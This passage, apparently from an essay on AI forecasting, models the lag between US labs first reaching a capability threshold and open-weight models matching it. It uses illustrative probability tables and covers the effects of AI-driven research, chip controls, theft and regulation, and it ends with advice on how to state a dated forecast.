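Uncertainty about the lag adds less than half a month to the standard deviation. Uncertainty about first arrival accounts for 94% of the variance (144 of 153). If the errors follow a bell curve, an 80% range is about 31 months wide for first arrival and about 32 for open weights.

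Even knowing the lag to the day would therefore narrow the forecast range for a distant threshold by only about a month. Most of the uncertainty is about when US labs will reach the threshold, so a forecast that gives US labs a single year and open weights a two-year range wrongly attributes the uncertainty to the lag.

Once a lab reaches the threshold, the date of first arrival is known, and only the three-month uncertainty in the lag remains. The 80% range for open weights then falls to less than eight months. This is why forecasters in June 2026 could give a fairly narrow range for when others would match Mythos Preview, but not for when the next comparable jump would come.

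### An illustrative projection

A bell curve is convenient, but a short list of scenarios shows more clearly that the lag could be unusually long. The probabilities below are illustrative and do not come from any survey or model.

First arrival is in mid-2027, mid-2028 or mid-2029, with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. Open weights follow after six, 12 or 24 months, with probabilities of 50%, 35% and 15%. If the lag does not depend on the date of first arrival, the probability of each combination is the product of the two:

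| First arrival | Six-month lag | 12-month lag | 24-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 (40%) | End of 2027: 20% | Mid-2028: 14% | Mid-2029: 6% |
| Mid-2028 (35%) | End of 2028: 17.5% | Mid-2029: 12.25% | Mid-2030: 5.25% |
| Mid-2029 (25%) | End of 2029: 12.5% | Mid-2030: 8.75% | Mid-2031: 3.75% |

The chance that open weights have arrived by a given date is the sum of the probabilities of all combinations that fall on or before that date. By the end of 2028, for example, it is 20% + 14% + 17.5%, or 51.5%.

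These figures assume that some capable developer always publishes its weights. If there is only an 80% chance that anyone ever does, each figure falls by a fifth. Assuming that nobody ever publishes in the other 20% of cases is probably too pessimistic, because more developers can afford to reach a given level each year. The last column of the next table therefore assumes an extra delay of 18 months in those cases.

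| Open weights by the end of | Someone always publishes | 80% chance that anyone publishes | 80% chance of publication on time, otherwise 18 months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 16% | 16% |
| 2028 | 51.5% | 41% | 41% |
| 2029 | 82% | 66% | 73% |
| 2030 | 96% | 77% | 91% |

The treatment of unpublished weights makes no difference before 2029 but changes the 2030 figure by 14 percentage points. It also matters whether "open weights in 2028" means that 2028 is the most likely year or that there is a 50% chance of open weights by the end of that year. If the chance of publication is 80%, the chance that open weights are available at the end of 2028 is below 50%.

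Here the lag contributes about 30% of the variance in the arrival date, even before adding any doubt about publication, compared with 6% in the earlier calculation. Most of the increase comes from the 15% chance of a two-year wait. No lag in 2025 or 2026 was that long, but the projection should include the possibility because the conditions that kept lags short could change.

### What could break the past lag

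The table shows which way each date would move if one condition changed and everything else stayed the same.

| Change | First arrival | Chinese labs | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up research at US labs only | Earlier | No change | No change |
| AI speeds up research everywhere | Earlier | Earlier | Earlier |
| US labs keep their best models private | No change, but the public learns later | Later | Later |
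| Chinese labs stop publishing weights | No change | No change | Later, possibly never |
| Tighter chip controls on China | No change | Later | Later |
| Looser chip controls on China | No change | Earlier | Earlier |
| China steals a leading US model | No change | Earlier | No change, unless someone publishes it |
| A law slows US labs only | Later | No change or slightly later | No change or slightly later |
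| An international agreement slows all labs | Later | Later | Later |
| A law restricts the release of weights | No change | No change | Later |

AI-driven research is the most important case because it could bring first arrival forward without helping followers. Suppose that at its old pace a US lab would reach a threshold in 24 months, and open-weight developers would reach it six months later, in 30. If AI doubles the US lab's pace and nobody else's, the lab will take 12 months and open-weight developers will still take 30, so the lag will grow from six months to 18. Anyone who moved first arrival forward but kept the old lag would expect open-weight models to reach the threshold a year too early.

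Early first arrival and a long lag would then tend to occur together, so the independence assumed above would not hold. For example, if first arrival in mid-2027 probably meant that a US lab had pulled well ahead, a six-month lag might have a 15% chance and a 24-month lag a 50% chance in that case only, the reverse of the probabilities used above. The chance of open weights by the end of 2027, before allowing for unpublished weights, would fall from 20% to 6%, and the chance by the end of 2028 would fall from 51.5% to 37.5%. The figures for 2029 and 2030 would stay the same.

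Labs that are behind might get the same boost a little later. If Chinese labs' progress also doubled in speed once their models reached the level at which the American speed-up began, the lag would stay at six months, although the gap in capability would double. Chinese labs are unlikely to match the speed-up fully while they have fewer chips, because automated researchers need computing power both to operate and to run experiments.

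Secrecy at US labs would lengthen the true lag, because nobody can distil a model without access to its outputs. It would also hide part of that increase, because the public would start measuring the lag only after learning about the model. A forecast should therefore specify which date it counts from.

Chip controls were tightening in late 2026. Nvidia, which had already stopped sales to China, stopped shipping AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia in November, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). The same digest cites a Bloomberg report that some of Nvidia's most powerful chips, which it is barred from exporting to China, had reached at least two data centres there. Because some chips get past the controls and Chinese labs can keep using those they already have, the controls' effect would grow over several years.

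The earlier formula implies that doubling the leader's advantage in computing power would lengthen the wait by roughly ln 2 / ln g years, where g is the factor by which the follower's effective computing power grows each year. That is about four months if g is 10 and nearly eight if g is 3. Looser controls that halved the advantage would shorten the wait by the same amount.

Theft could cut the lag for the Chinese government or a Chinese lab almost to zero. Lifland and colleagues think that if a US company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training method and perhaps the weights. China could use stolen weights at once, but would still need chips and a training run to use a stolen method. Neither theft would directly bring the open-weight date forward, since a state would have little reason to release a model it had stolen. Projections should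 therefore give states a separate date from criminals and individuals, who mostly depend on public releases or paid services.

New laws could make these dates earlier or later, depending on whom they bind. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross a limit until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, linked the idea to labs' earlier agreement with the White House to set safety standards.

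Even a strict limit on pretraining loss would not stop progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss still improved about half as fast as the open-weight frontier. If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov is unsure about, such a limit would at most halve the pace of progress.

A cap on US labs alone would cause a shorter delay. Suppose a US lab would reach a threshold in 12 months and a Chinese lab in 18. If the cap halved the US lab's pace, that lab would need 24 months, so the Chinese lab would reach the threshold first, only six months later than the US lab would have without the cap. The delay could be longer if the Chinese lab relied on learning from American models. An agreement covering both countries would avoid this problem but would be harder to reach and verify.

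### How to state a date

A useful forecast states the threshold and the test for whether a model has reached it. An undefined term such as "dangerous autonomous agents" lets the forecaster choose a favourable definition afterwards. The test should specify how many attempts and how large a budget the model gets, and whether it must run from released weights or can run on a developer's service.

The forecast should also attach a probability to its range. The Longterm Wiki's "2027–2028" could mean that any other year is almost impossible, or just that these two are the most likely. An 80% range should miss about one time in five, so a single miss doesn't show that the range was too narrow, but a forecaster whose 80% ranges miss half the time should widen them. The forecast should give a separate probability that nobody publishes the weights by the last date, since a range of years can't express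 it.

Access to a capability and harm from it need separate forecasts, because adding a fixed delay to the access date would leave out differences in attackers' skill and in how quickly defenders act. A forecast of harm should specify what would count as evidence, such as a public attribution by a government agency.

Finally, a forecast should have a scheduled revision date. Kokotajlo and his colleagues planned quarterly updates, which seems about right when expected dates can move by more than a year within three months. Some events should prompt an immediate revision, such as a confirmed first arrival, a major theft, or a decision by several Chinese labs to stop releasing their weights.

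With the illustrative numbers above, a complete forecast might read like this:

There is a 41% chance that by 31 December 2028 anyone will be able to download a model that completes the hardest of AISI's new cyber ranges in at least three of ten attempts, with 100 million tokens per attempt. The chance rises to 77% by 31 December 2030. The remaining 23% includes a 20% chance that no capable developer ever publishes such a model. The forecast covers only access to the model. The next revision is due on 31 March 2027, or within two weeks of any closed model passing the test.
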